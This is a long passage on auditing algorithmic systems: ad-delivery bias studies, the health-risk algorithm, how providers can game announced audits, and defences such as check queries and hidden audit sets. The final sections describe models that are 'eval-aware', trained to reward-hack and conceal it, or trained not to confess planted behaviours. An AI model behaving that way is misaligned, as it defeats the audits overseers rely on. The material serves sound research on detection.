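An early experiment did not rule out most of these possibilities. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) ran 1,000 simulated browsers. Their software randomly set the gender on Google's ad settings page to female for half of them and male for the other half. All the browsers then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected the ads Google placed on the *Times of India* site. The team trained a classifier on 900 browsers to guess the gender setting from the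 ads. It was right for 93% of the other 100, and a permutation test gave an adjusted p-value below 0.00005. Ads for a coaching service that promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group.

The browsers followed the same instructions and clicked on nothing, so differences in users' behaviour cannot explain the result. But the coaching service may have asked Google to favour men, other advertisers may have outbid it for women, or Google's algorithm may have expected more clicks from men. Datta and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which explanation was right. When they repeated the test two months later, the ads appeared only 48 times, all in the male group, and the overall difference between the groups was no longer significant. An outsider cannot know whether Google, the coaching service or its competitors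 had changed something between the tests.

In another of their experiments, browsers that had visited 100 websites about substance abuse received more than 3,300 ads for one rehabilitation centre, while the control group received none. Google might have inferred an addiction, or the centre might have paid to advertise to people who had visited its website, which was among the 100. An auditor could test the second explanation by repeating the experiment without that website. If the ads still appeared, advertising to previous visitors could not fully explain them.

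#### The price of reaching women

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) looked for a gender disparity in ad delivery and for its cause. They advertised careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics on Facebook in 191 countries. Facebook displayed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The researchers had set no preference for either gender, so their choice of audience could not explain the difference.

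Lambrecht and Tucker then examined several other explanations. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), which counts against the idea that Facebook had learned that women were not interested. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap was no larger in countries where women had less education or took less part in the labour market, so the algorithm did not seem to be reproducing local prejudice. However, Facebook's suggested bid, which averaged 45 cents per click, was about five cents higher for women. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that retailers and other advertisers were competing for women's attention, and that an algorithm designed to spend the budget efficiently had therefore shown the ad to more men than women. They add that publishing the code would not have exposed the problem, because readers would have seen only an algorithm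 designed to minimise advertisers' costs.

The click rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only the women to whom Facebook chose to show the ad. If Facebook picked the women most likely to click, their rate could be high even if it expected little interest from other women. Becker's outcome test has the same flaw, because it judges a decision by the average result among those selected. The evidence on price is also indirect. The advertiser paid almost exactly the same per click for men and women, about 12 cents. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that this is because the advertiser set the same maximum bid for both and lost the more expensive auctions for women, but they could not observe those auctions. They state the price explanation as fact in the abstract of the version published in 2019, but in the 2018 text they call the evidence on other advertisers' bids "suggestive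 rather than conclusive".

Price does not explain every such gap. For *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) ran a campaign aimed at high schools. Girls and boys cost the same to reach, but girls received 24 fewer impressions on average. When Lambrecht and Tucker repeated their test on Instagram, women were more expensive to reach than men and clicked less often, so either factor could have contributed to the gap there.

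#### Separating the market from the platform's predictions

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by running the same ad on Facebook, targeting the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people it reached fell from over 55% with the lowest budgets to under 45% with the highest. The advertiser's budget alone could therefore change who saw an ad, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

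The team then kept the budget, target audience and timing the same and changed only the content. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. Both ads faced the same competition for the same people, so competition alone could not explain why their audiences differed.

Facebook might have learned from the first viewers' reactions, or it might have classified the pictures before anyone saw them. To find out which, Ali and colleagues made 98% transparent copies of ten pictures, five stereotypically of interest to men and five to women. People saw only a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. When the team targeted all US adults, the hidden "male" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% male, and the hidden "female" pictures reached one about 45% male. The visible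 originals produced almost the same figures. Viewers could not have reacted to differences they could not see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images automatically.

In this rare case, an external test revealed part of how a system produces its outputs. The team still did not know how the classifier worked, what data it had been trained on or how Facebook combined its results with the bids.

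Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 types of job, again with the same target audience, budget and timing. The audience that saw the ads for lumber jobs was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

Even an auditor who fully understood both influences might not be able to say how much of a gap each one caused. Suppose a platform multiplies each bid by a factor for the expected response. An employer bids 10 cents for everyone, and the factor for its ad is 1.2 for men and 1.0 for women. The ad must beat a value of 9 to reach a man and 11 to reach a woman. It scores 12 for men and wins, but scores 10 for women and loses. The ad would win both auctions if women were as cheap to reach as men, or if the platform expected the same response from women as from men. Either change would close the whole gap, so it makes no sense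 to attribute half to each difference.

#### Ruling out qualifications

Facebook could have defended the lumber result by arguing that more men have experience in the industry. This explanation mattered because US law lets employers advertise according to genuine occupational requirements. Imana and colleagues tested it by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed in gender balance. For example, Domino's and Instacart both needed delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while over half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller.

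If the platform considers only qualifications, women's share of each ad's audience should be about the same as their share of the qualified people who are online while both ads run. The auditor cannot measure the latter share but does not need to, because it is the same for both ads. A significant difference in the share of women between the two audiences indicates that the platform responded to something other than qualifications.

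LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the gender of the people who saw an ad, but it does report their counties. The team used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of men from half the state's counties and women from the other half, so that a recipient's county revealed their gender. In some trials they swapped the counties.

On Facebook, all nine trials (three for each pair of jobs) showed a significant difference that matched the companies' existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine trials was significant, and barely so. With nine tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 37%.

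The LinkedIn result does not prove that LinkedIn delivered the ads neutrally. In one trial, women made up 54% of the Instacart ad's audience and 49% of the Domino's ad's audience, counting only impressions for which the team could infer gender. With about 450 such impressions for each ad, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about nine percentage points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

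The team also tested whether the advertiser's goal caused the gaps. They had first asked Facebook to find people likely to take an action such as applying. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each pair. The advertiser's goal may therefore have widened the gaps, but it was not the only cause.

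Even this design cannot rule out several explanations. Facebook's algorithm may have learned from the people who clicked on each company's earlier ads, or women may have been more interested in working for Instacart because they already used it. Imana and colleagues argue that neither would count as a difference in qualifications. That may be all that matters to an employer facing a legal claim, but an engineer trying to fix the algorithm would still not know which cause to address.

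The ad delivery system has changed since these studies. According to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Facebook's owner, Meta, introduced a system in 2023 to reduce bias in the delivery of housing ads and later extended it to employment and credit ads. Outside auditors still see only aggregated reports of whom an ad reached, so they cannot follow any single auction.

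### The health-risk algorithm

A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues went further because the researchers knew what the model had been built to predict. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for additional care. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) summarises the findings. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted the future cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses.

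Suppose two patients have the same chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $8,000 next year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and will cost $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, even though they are equally ill. If the health system compares predicted costs with actual costs, it will find no error.

With black-box access, an auditor could have changed the race on a patient's record and compared the scores. If the model did not use race, the scores would have been the same. An auditor with the patients' medical records could have found that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score, but several causes could have explained this, such as missing diagnoses or too few Black patients in the training data.

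Knowing the target allowed a more specific test. If using cost as the target caused the disparity, Black and white patients with the same score should have similar costs but different levels of illness, and a target closer to medical need should reduce the disparity. Ragnedda and Ruiu report that replacing cost with such a target would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who can only submit queries cannot make this comparison, because it requires a new model with a different target.

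The choice of target explains why the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients, but not why health systems had spent less on them. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the lower spending to unequal access to care, which examining the algorithm could not establish.

### Whether race can be changed like a switch

So far, the examples have treated race as something an auditor can change while keeping everything else fixed. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this misunderstands what race is. In her view, social practices that sort people and treat them differently create racial categories, so race is not a separate property that a person has in addition to a neighbourhood, a school and a family history. If an auditor removes everything associated with being Black, no isolated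 "race" is left to change.

Suppose an auditor tests whether a model responds to race by editing the real résumé of an applicant who attended a historically Black college. If the auditor changes only the name, the applicant appears to be a white graduate of that college, and the model may respond differently just because that combination is unusual. If the auditor also changes the college, the test measures the response to both changes together. No statistical rule determines which version is correct. The auditor has to decide what counts as part of race and which kinds of unequal treatment are unfair, which are the questions the test was supposed to help answer.

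One reply is that auditors do not need to change anyone's race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), proposed studying the effect of perceived race, which a researcher can vary through a name or a photograph. Datta and colleagues similarly described the gender setting in their experiment as a surrogate, because they could not create real people who differed only in gender. This approach works well for software, because the claim that a model gives lower scores to résumés with names typical of Black Americans is precise, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

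In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept that race has many components, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and recommend studying those that can vary. An auditor following their advice would change the name, college and address separately and then together, and report each result.

These replies justify the experiments but not every conclusion people draw from them. An auditor needs no theory of race to show that a score depends on a name. But to call that dependence racial discrimination, the auditor also has to explain what the name means to the people who read it and why the response is wrong. Datta and colleagues accept a version of this point. They believe the difference they found was unjust, but say that no scientific study can demonstrate injustice.

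Kohler-Hausmann's argument also complicates the comparison between models A and B. If Black families live in the southern district because landlords and lenders kept them out of the north, a penalty for living there is not clearly separate from a penalty for being Black. The extra query would still show which input the model uses, but people could reasonably disagree about whether that matters morally.

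### When an auditor does not need the cause

Many findings are useful even when their cause is unknown. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio, or show that a feed recommends harmful videos to 15-year-olds, without knowing how the system works. Lambrecht and Tucker note that a claim of disparate impact, unlike one of disparate treatment, does not require proof that the employer intended to discriminate. A worker who sues must still identify the practice that caused the disparity, but an auditor can often do that by comparing selection rates at each stage of hiring, without looking inside the model.

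Datta and colleagues would likewise have been concerned about the disparity in the executive job ads even if an algorithm had simply calculated that men were more likely to click. An employer can also act on a disparity before anyone has explained it, by suspending the hiring tool or having people review the applicants it rejected.

A lasting repair usually depends on the cause. If an ad reaches few women because they are expensive to reach, a larger budget may help. If the platform's software has classified the picture as one for men, the advertiser can try another picture. If the algorithm has learned from years of clicks, only the platform can change it. Lambrecht and Tucker tried running separate campaigns for men and women, each with enough money to reach the same number of people, but Facebook rejected the ads because its rules against discrimination barred employers from aiming a job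 ad at only one sex.

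## Auditing a provider that knows it is being tested

Meta's Ad Library lets the public search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword. In 2024 regulators in Japan used it to look for fraudulent ads, such as fake celebrity endorsements. Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents about these searches and published a report in December 2025, which Interaksyon reprinted as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). According to the documents, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, and its staff realised that the regulators were using the searches as a "simple test" of its work against scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find such ads, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

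In the documents, Meta's teams described their aim as making such ads "not findable" by officials, reporters and other investigators. A few months later, staff wrote in a memo that they had found fewer than 100 of the ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Japan did not introduce the requirement, and Meta later used the tactic in other countries. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that removing scam ads was not misleading, because the company deleted them from its platforms as well as the library. He said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

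Stone may be right that each deletion protected users, but the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair sample of the ads. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the usual searches find 1,000 of them. If staff delete those 1,000, the number of scam ads falls by only 10%, but the same searches now find none. The regulators could have tried search terms that nobody had used before, or asked a random sample of users to record the ads they saw. User reports are a better measure because they do not depend on search terms, but Stone's figure came from Meta and was not specific to Japan. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act and called on it to overhaul its handling of scam ads (AsiaOne, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

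### What an announced audit certifies

An auditor of the résumé tool would face a similar problem if the provider set up a special interface for the audit. Suppose the auditor submits 400 résumés and finds only a small gap between the results for men and women. That finding covers only those 400 results. To conclude that the tool treats real applicants the same way, the auditor must also assume that the interface runs the same model, with the same settings, as the employer's application form.

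An auditor cannot confirm from the answers alone that the interface behaves like the platform itself. A fair tool and an interface that imitates one could return identical answers, and no number of queries would then tell them apart. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, conclude that such an audit certifies the interface and not the platform.

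In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a provider that sometimes reported a classifier's answer to a different input. They then trained a detector to identify the false reports. When the detector saw only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. It did better when it could also see the classifiers' scores and internal values.

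Answers in an audit can also differ from ordinary ones without any intent to deceive. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data TikTok supplied through its official research interface and what its public interface showed, which could have been technical faults. In the Facebook experiment of 2020, Meta's emergency measures against misinformation changed the ranked feed while researchers were studying it. Goyal and colleagues note that models are becoming "eval-aware", or able to recognise tests, so a language model may behave differently in an audit even if its provider has changed nothing.

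Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually have to notify a platform before they audit it. The report on an announced audit should therefore make a limited claim, such as "On 3 March, the audit interface passed 30% of the men's résumés and 28% of the women's." A claim that the tool treats men and women alike needs evidence from outside the interface.

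### How few answers can change a result

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many false answers it would take to reverse an audit's verdict. Suppose the auditor accepts a demographic parity gap of up to ε, and the model's true gap on the audit set, d, is larger. Changing one answer changes one group's selection rate by 1 divided by the number of people in that group. The effect is greatest in the smaller group. If that group has n_min members, one changed answer can reduce the gap by at most 1/n_min. The number of changed answers, m, must therefore be at least:

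m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min, rounded up to a whole number

With 400 queries split equally between men and women, n_min is 200. To hide a gap 0.01 above the limit, the provider would have to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If only 40 of the 400 résumés were women's, changing one answer could hide an excess of up to 0.025. Balanced groups therefore make an audit harder to manipulate.

An audit of 400 queries cannot reliably measure a gap of 0.01. With selection rates of about 30% and 22%, the 95% interval extends almost 9 percentage points on either side of the measured gap. The audit could detect an excess of 10 points, and to hide it the provider would have to change at least 20 answers, or 5% of the total. A larger audit reduces the sampling error but does not increase this percentage. With 4,000 balanced queries, the provider would have to change at least 200 answers to hide the same excess, which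 is still 5%.

The four-fifths rule is just as sensitive near its threshold. If the tool passes 60 of 200 men and 44 of 200 women, the impact ratio is 0.73. If it passed four more women, the ratio would be 0.8, which meets the threshold. An auditor can report this margin along with the ratio, so that readers know the verdict depends on four answers out of 400.

### Check queries

A check query is an input for which the auditor already knows the system's true answer. For example, the auditor could submit a résumé through the employer's ordinary application form, record the result, and later include the same résumé in the announced audit. A different answer suggests that the audit interface does not behave like the public service.

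Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance that at least one check query exposes a false answer. If the audit has n queries, of which k are check queries, and the provider changes m answers, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that a check query goes unrecognised. If the provider recognises none of them, q is 1, and each check query has an m/n chance of being among the changed answers. All k escape with a probability of (1 − m/n)ᵏ. With 400 queries in total and 20 check queries, the formula gives these results:

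| Changed answers | Chance of detection if the provider recognises no check queries | Chance of detection if it recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 18% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 40 | 88% | 64% |

Twenty check queries are therefore a reasonable safeguard against extensive changes but a poor one against two or four changed answers. For a 90% chance of catching two changed answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 270 of the 400 queries. With that many known answers, the auditor could nearly measure the gap without the provider's special interface.

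The formula also assumes that an honest provider always gives the same answer to the same query. If a language model changes its decision on 1% of identical résumés, 20 check queries will produce at least one mismatch in 18% of audits of honest providers. The auditor should first measure how often the public service gives different answers to identical queries, and investigate only if the mismatches exceed that rate. An update between the two submissions could also explain a mismatch, so the auditor should submit both queries close together and record the system version.

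Godinot and colleagues suggest that paid volunteers could supply the true answers instead. This works only if the correct answer is obvious. Two recruiters may disagree about whether a résumé deserves an interview, and a tool may disagree with a recruiter simply because it is wrong. The auditor needs to know how the system normally answers, which may differ from how it should answer.

### How far a model can differ after the audit

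Even if every answer in the audit is genuine, the provider can replace the model the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a finite audit can rule out. In their analysis, an auditor checks B decisions about people in a fixed set. The model the provider later releases must make the same B decisions but may treat everyone else differently.

Suppose men have the higher selection rate. Two kinds of change would widen the gap, which are accepting a man whom the audited model rejected and rejecting a woman whom it accepted. Let N be the number of rejected men and accepted women together, and s_max the size of the larger group. The auditor can check at most B of these N decisions, and changing any of the rest would widen the gap by at least 1/s_max. Whichever decisions the auditor checks, the gap could therefore still grow by at least:

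(N − B) ÷ s_max, or zero if B is larger than N

For example, suppose four of six men and two of six women pass, a gap of 2/6. The two rejected men and the two accepted women give N = 4. If the auditor checks two of these four decisions, the other two could still change, widening the gap by (4 − 2)/6 to 4/6.

For the résumé tool, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selection rates of 30% and 22%, N is 920, the sum of 700 rejected men and 220 selected women. If an audit covers 400 of these 920 decisions, the gap could still grow by 52 percentage points, from 8 to 60. A random sample of 400 from all 2,000 decisions would include only about 184 of the 920, so the gap could grow by about 74 points. Verma and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a representative sample gives a better estimate of the current gap but leaves more of the decisions that could widen it open to change.

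These figures assume the worst case, in which the provider can release any model that repeats the audited decisions, even one that memorises them and follows an entirely different rule for everyone else. The assumption is not absurd, because very large models can memorise arbitrary answers, but simple models are much more constrained. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regressions and small neural networks that still matched the audited decisions, the gaps grew much less than in the worst case. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression could deviate very little once the auditor had checked about 50 people. The bound therefore measures how much the audit leaves unproved without further evidence about the model or its later decisions, and does not predict what providers will do.

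### Comparing the defences

Auditors can protect a test in several ways, some of which need much more cooperation from the provider than others.

| Defence | What the auditor needs | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced queries through the public service | Submissions that look like ordinary use | Nothing |
| Private prior knowledge | Reliable labelled cases that the provider has not seen | Answer the audit queries |
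| Hidden audit set | A large, representative pool of inputs, plus check queries | Answer the whole pool and run special software |
| Cryptographic proof | A fixed model and a precise property to verify | Generate the proof, at extra computing cost |
| Repeated checks after release | New inputs or decision records, and continuing access | Keep the access open |

#### Unannounced queries

An auditor can test what users receive by querying the public service, as long as the provider does not recognise the auditor. Audits with paired applications and synthetic users already work this way, and they face the legal and practical difficulties described earlier. However, the auditor may be able to submit only a few hundred inputs, and the public service may not accept all the information that the audit interface does.

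An auditor can use the announced interface for most queries and check a sample of the answers against the public service. The records from the two may not match exactly. For example, the audit interface might have a field for sex while the application form has only a name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore estimate how often an honest provider would produce an apparent mismatch. Their method of inferring sex from French first names was right 94.2% of the time, so an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. It would produce more than 12 in fewer than 5% of audits, so finding 13 gives an auditor reason to investigate.

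In a simulation with US census data, they report that 127 comparisons out of 750 queries detected manipulation 70% of the time. Their formula gives a rate close to 100% for the same inputs, so the 70% needs checking. They also prove that the auditor must estimate the error rate from independent data, such as a census. A provider that supplies the error rate itself can set it high enough to make real discrepancies look like ordinary errors.

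#### Private prior knowledge

An auditor who cannot use the public service may still be able to detect altered answers by using knowledge of the task. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor with a private set of cases and their correct answers. A competent model should get most of these cases right. If the answers in the audit show no gap between groups but contain far more errors than comparable models make, the provider may have altered them.

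The reference cases must stay private. The researchers prove that a platform that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always give answers that appear both fair and honest. They also assume that the platform receives all the queries at once, which is the worst case for the auditor. Sending the queries one at a time gives the platform less information when it answers each one, and lets the auditor choose later queries based on earlier answers.

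This method works better on easier tasks. The researchers simulated audits of models that predicted employment from census records or recognised features in photographs of celebrities, using between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases. When the task was to detect smiles, the gap that a platform could hide shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three examples, the platform could still hide some of the gap even with large samples. Unmanipulated models give similar answers about smiles, so altered answers are easier to detect. Hiring is probably more like the harder tasks, because competent recruiters often disagree. The method also fails if the reference answers show no gap between the groups, because the auditor then has no reason to suspect equal rates.

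#### Hidden audit sets

Godinot and colleagues propose to let the provider see a large pool of inputs without learning which ones the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a pool, for example 2,000 résumés.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole pool and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it cannot change them later without detection.
3. The auditor picks 400 résumés at random and retrieves their answers by private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone read entries in a database without revealing which ones.
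4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 400 answers and compares the check queries with their known answers.

The provider does not have to change its model, and the auditor learns no more about it than in an ordinary audit of 400 queries. In the researchers' tests, each retrieval took from about 0.001 to 3.6 seconds, depending on the size of the database.

The provider can no longer concentrate false answers on the audit set. To be confident of passing, it has to reduce the gap across the whole pool. It also has to reduce the gap by more than the auditor requires, because a random sample may have a larger gap than the pool. In a simulation with COMPAS data, race as the protected attribute and 20 check queries, the chance of detection rose from 37% in an ordinary audit to 60% with a hidden set. With 50 check queries, it rose from 68% to 90%.

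Most of this benefit depends on how cautious the provider is. In an ordinary audit, the simulated provider removed half of the gap. With a hidden set, the researchers assumed it would remove the whole gap to be safer, so the share of false answers doubled. A provider that accepted roughly an even chance of failing would need to change about the same share of answers as before, and the check queries would catch it no more often. A hidden set therefore forces a dishonest provider to accept a greater risk of either failing the audit or being caught. The hidden set helped little when one group was very small. In a dataset of online posts where the smaller language group made up 8% of the pool, the chance of detection with 50 check queries rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

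The pool must also resemble the cases the system handles in practice. The provider knows that every input in the pool belongs to an audit, so the method cannot by itself show that the public service would give the same answers. Auditors still need to send queries through the public service to check this.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A provider could use a cryptographic fingerprint to commit to one model, then prove that the model's selection rates on an agreed dataset differ by less than 5 percentage points. The auditor could verify the calculation without seeing the model. Other researchers have designed proofs that a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint, or that a system's decisions were fair on the data it received during use.

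These proofs give stronger guarantees than statistical tests, but only about the statement they cover. A proof about a fixed model does not show that the employer's application form uses that model, or that the dataset resembles the real applicants. To show that the form uses the model, the provider would also have to attach a proof to its everyday decisions. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that a proof can confirm a calculation without confirming that its inputs were the model's real answers, and that such schemes usually assume an honest auditor.

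Zero-knowledge proofs require the provider's active participation and can take a lot of computation. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues add that current regulation does not support them. Secure hardware, which runs a program in a protected part of a computer chip, is an alternative, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

#### Repeated checks after release

None of these methods prevents the provider from changing the model after the audit, unless the proof covers later decisions. The auditor can repeat the test, but should use new inputs each time, because in the worst case that Verma and colleagues describe, the new model gives the same answers to all the old queries. Old inputs remain useful for detecting ordinary updates.

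Repeating a small test also gives the auditor more chances to find a gap. If the résumé tool passes 30% of men and 22% of women, one test with 200 of each has about a 45% chance of finding a significant difference. Four such tests with different résumés have about a 91% chance of finding at least one. But the auditor needs a stricter threshold for each test, because running more tests also raises the chance of a false positive.

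Where the law and the contract allow it, the auditor should also analyse decisions about real applicants. A provider can easily give an auditor's test cases special treatment, but it can change the selection rates in its real decisions only by accepting or rejecting different people. It could still falsify the records, so the auditor needs logs that reveal later changes. The auditor can also ask a random sample of applicants what decision they received and compare their replies with the logs.

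## What access beyond inputs and outputs adds

An auditor can use queries and decision logs to learn what a system did. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit also needs access to the model's internals and information about how the provider built and uses it, and they list five limits of black-box access. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing company, responded to the list in *Black box auditing is fine*, a February 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She calls the five points "all wrong", although she begins her answers to three of them by agreeing.

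### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues first argue that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. O'Neil replies that she avoids guessing by analysing all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated actual people. This is a good answer for the résumé tool, where the complaint concerns real applicants. But companies hand over those records voluntarily or because a regulator insists, so she already has more than the black-box access that Casper and colleagues criticise. Past records also omit cases that have not happened yet, such as a résumé with hidden text telling the model to award 100 points.

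An outside auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately, for example by testing a filter without the model behind it. O'Neil accepts this but says that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix the system should find the fault. Knowing whether something is going wrong may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to suspend a hiring tool, but a worker suing under Title VII must also identify the practice that caused the disparity.

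Casper and colleagues disagree most sharply with O'Neil over misleading results. They warn that a system can pass a simple test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and that a provider who knows the test can adjust the answers. O'Neil does not mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a battery of tests. An auditor can check for that consistency in a hiring tool that makes thousands of logged decisions a month, but not easily in a chatbot that might give dangerous instructions once in a million conversations. If an auditor sees no failures in n independent queries, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Ten thousand clean answers are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean answers.

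The two sides partly agree about explanations. Casper and colleagues consider black-box explanation methods unreliable, while O'Neil thinks that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should measure harm instead. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio without explaining how the algorithm works. However, Casper and colleagues point out that people harmed by automated decisions in the EU may have a right to an explanation, and an auditor checking whether a rejected applicant received a true one has to know how the system reached its decision.

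Black-box audits offer little help with repairs. The provider can train the model on the examples that failed, but the underlying problem may remain. O'Neil replies that auditors who are also paid to fix problems have an incentive to find problems, or to find only those they can fix. That is a good reason to leave repairs to the provider, but someone independent may still have to judge whether a repair will last. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety measures. Testing the model's outputs beforehand would not have revealed how fragile those measures were.

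Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different kinds of system in mind. O'Neil audits systems that make many recorded decisions about people. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with general-purpose models, whose worst behaviour may be rare and may not have happened yet.

### What an auditor can do with the internals

The lender's hypothetical models A and B gave identical scores throughout the audit set because race and district always matched. With white-box access, an auditor could tell them apart using a single application, without having to find a Black applicant from the northern district. The gradient of model A's score is −10 for race and 0 for district, while the gradient of model B's score is 0 for race and −10 for district. Gradients would not distinguish model B from model C, which estimates race from the district, because both respond only to the district.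 To tell B and C apart, the auditor would have to find the estimate of race inside the model or read the code that calculates it.

Gradients also make it easier to search for inputs that cause failures. An auditor who sees only outputs has to search by trial and error, whereas a gradient indicates which change to the input will move the model furthest towards the failure. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running such a search on open models and then using the results on the closed ones. An auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text. Fine-tuning the model can show whether a harmful ability that training suppressed comes back.

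Evidence that a problem is absent is harder to obtain. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had revealed liberal or conservative views, this would be stronger evidence against tailoring than any set of sample conversations. In practice an auditor can try only some classifiers, and one that fails may be too weak. A classifier that succeeds would not prove tailoring either, because a model can represent a user's politics without using them in its answer. To find out, the auditor would have to suppress that information and see whether the answer changes.

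### Auditing games

To test whether these tools help, researchers need models with known faults. In an auditing game, they train a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025. They had trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams had three days to discover the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

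This result supports deeper access, but the experiment was small. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. The 14 behaviours they planted in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B included flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku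 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
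| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. Neither technique improved on ordinary chat when the agent wrote its own prompts. Success rose only when a second model generated many varied prompts and ran them all. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's activations to try to make its answers more candid. Steered models often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to investigate false leads.

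The five white-box tools helped on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. On the hardest targets, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool, including the black-box ones, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

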